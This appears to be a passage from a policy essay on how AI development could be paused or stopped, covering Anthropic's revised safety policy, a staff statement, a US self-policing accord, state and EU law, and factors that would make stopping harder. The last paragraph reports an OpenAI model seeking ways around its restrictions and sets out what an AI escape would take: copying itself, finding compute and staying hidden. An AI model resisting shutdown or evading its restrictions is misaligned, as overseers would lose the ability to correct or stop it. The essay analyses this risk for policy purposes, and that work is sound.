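Anthropic has promised to publish where it stands relative to its policy, along with new safety and security measures, according to a post by Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat. He said the evaluators Anthropic plans to place inside the company are separate from METR's project. These evaluators would be useful here because they could notice a change as it happened.

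Anthropic once had a stronger rule, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. If three companies with the same rule were a month apart in development, none would have a significant lead, so none would pause, even if all three thought pausing was wise.

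thezvi argues that the change broke promises on which people had relied when making important decisions. The new policy gives the chief executive, the chief scientist, the board and the company's trust a say over major advances. But Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and thezvi concludes that it is a plan that depends on trusting the company. This reading is harsh but fair, because a rule that its author can rewrite in an emergency offers little protection in one.

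Employees could also force a decision. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed a public statement by staff of leading AI companies about the pace of development. Nearly half worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. Amodei, Clark, Pachocki and Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, were among those who signed by name, while 267 people signed anonymously. Signing doesn't oblige anyone to stop working, but training a frontier model requires specialists who are hard to replace. As long as AI can't do their work, a few hundred of them could delay a run by refusing to take part.

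### What the law allows

The US government has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves, ETV Bharat reports. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and the government can't enforce it in court.

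State laws mostly require companies to disclose information. California's law on frontier AI makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Developers must also give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which matters because an AI system can do research long before customers see it. A New York law with similar aims takes effect in January 2027. Disclosure can lead to public pressure or new legislation, but these laws weren't designed to let an official stop a training run.

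The European Union has stronger powers over models on its market. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to a model or withdraw it, and can fine developers that don't comply. It is much less clear how far these powers cover models that an American company uses only in its own laboratories, which are the models that would drive an acceleration.

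Congress could at least learn more by subpoenaing Anthropic, a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that thezvi supports. A subpoena could give legislators the parts of METR's report that the public can't read. The president also has emergency powers over industry. President Biden used one in 2023 to order developers to report large training runs, and President Trump later revoked the order. No court has decided whether such powers could be used to stop a training run.

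Even a clear legal power to switch off a model would need somebody able to use it. An official who receives a warning needs to know which data centre is involved, what the model is doing there and whether switching it off would interrupt a hospital's software. Inspectors already working inside the company could answer these questions in hours, while a regulator starting from nothing might need months.

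### What would make stopping harder later

Better training methods would weaken chip controls. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today will take about 1,100 in two years and about 370 in three. A government can easily find a data centre with 10,000 advanced chips, but many more organisations can afford 370. The most capable models will probably still need enormous data centres, so chip controls could keep slowing the leading developers even when the controls no longer limit who can train a model as capable as today's.

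Copies create a more permanent problem, because a company can delete its own weights or stop running them but can't recall a file that other people have downloaded. Stopping the next training run would still prevent a stronger model, but it wouldn't remove the one already in circulation. Protecting weights from theft therefore preserves the option to stop, which is why Anthropic links stronger security to its warning line.

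Companies may also come to depend on AI to check AI. During the September pause, OpenAI already used agents to look for weaknesses in its defences. If it had stopped every agent, it would have lost its best way to find them. A company could reduce this dependence by keeping older, well-understood models for monitoring and by regularly practising without the newest ones.

Stopping a training run leaves existing products working, but shutting down a deployed model might disrupt thousands of businesses that have built their software around it. The longer those businesses have relied on the model, the more reluctant a government would be to order a shutdown.

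The last difficulty is that an AI system might try to prevent people from stopping it. OpenAI's persistent model looked for ways around its restrictions while pursuing ordinary goals, and being switched off would interfere with almost any goal. But escaping a test environment is much easier than keeping thousands of chips running against their owner's wishes. A system would need to copy itself elsewhere, find someone to pay for the computing, and remain hidden. The companies' incidents are some evidence that agents can manage parts of the first task, at least briefly. They don't show that an agent could sustain itself for months, let alone train a more capable successor without anyone noticing how much electricity it was using.
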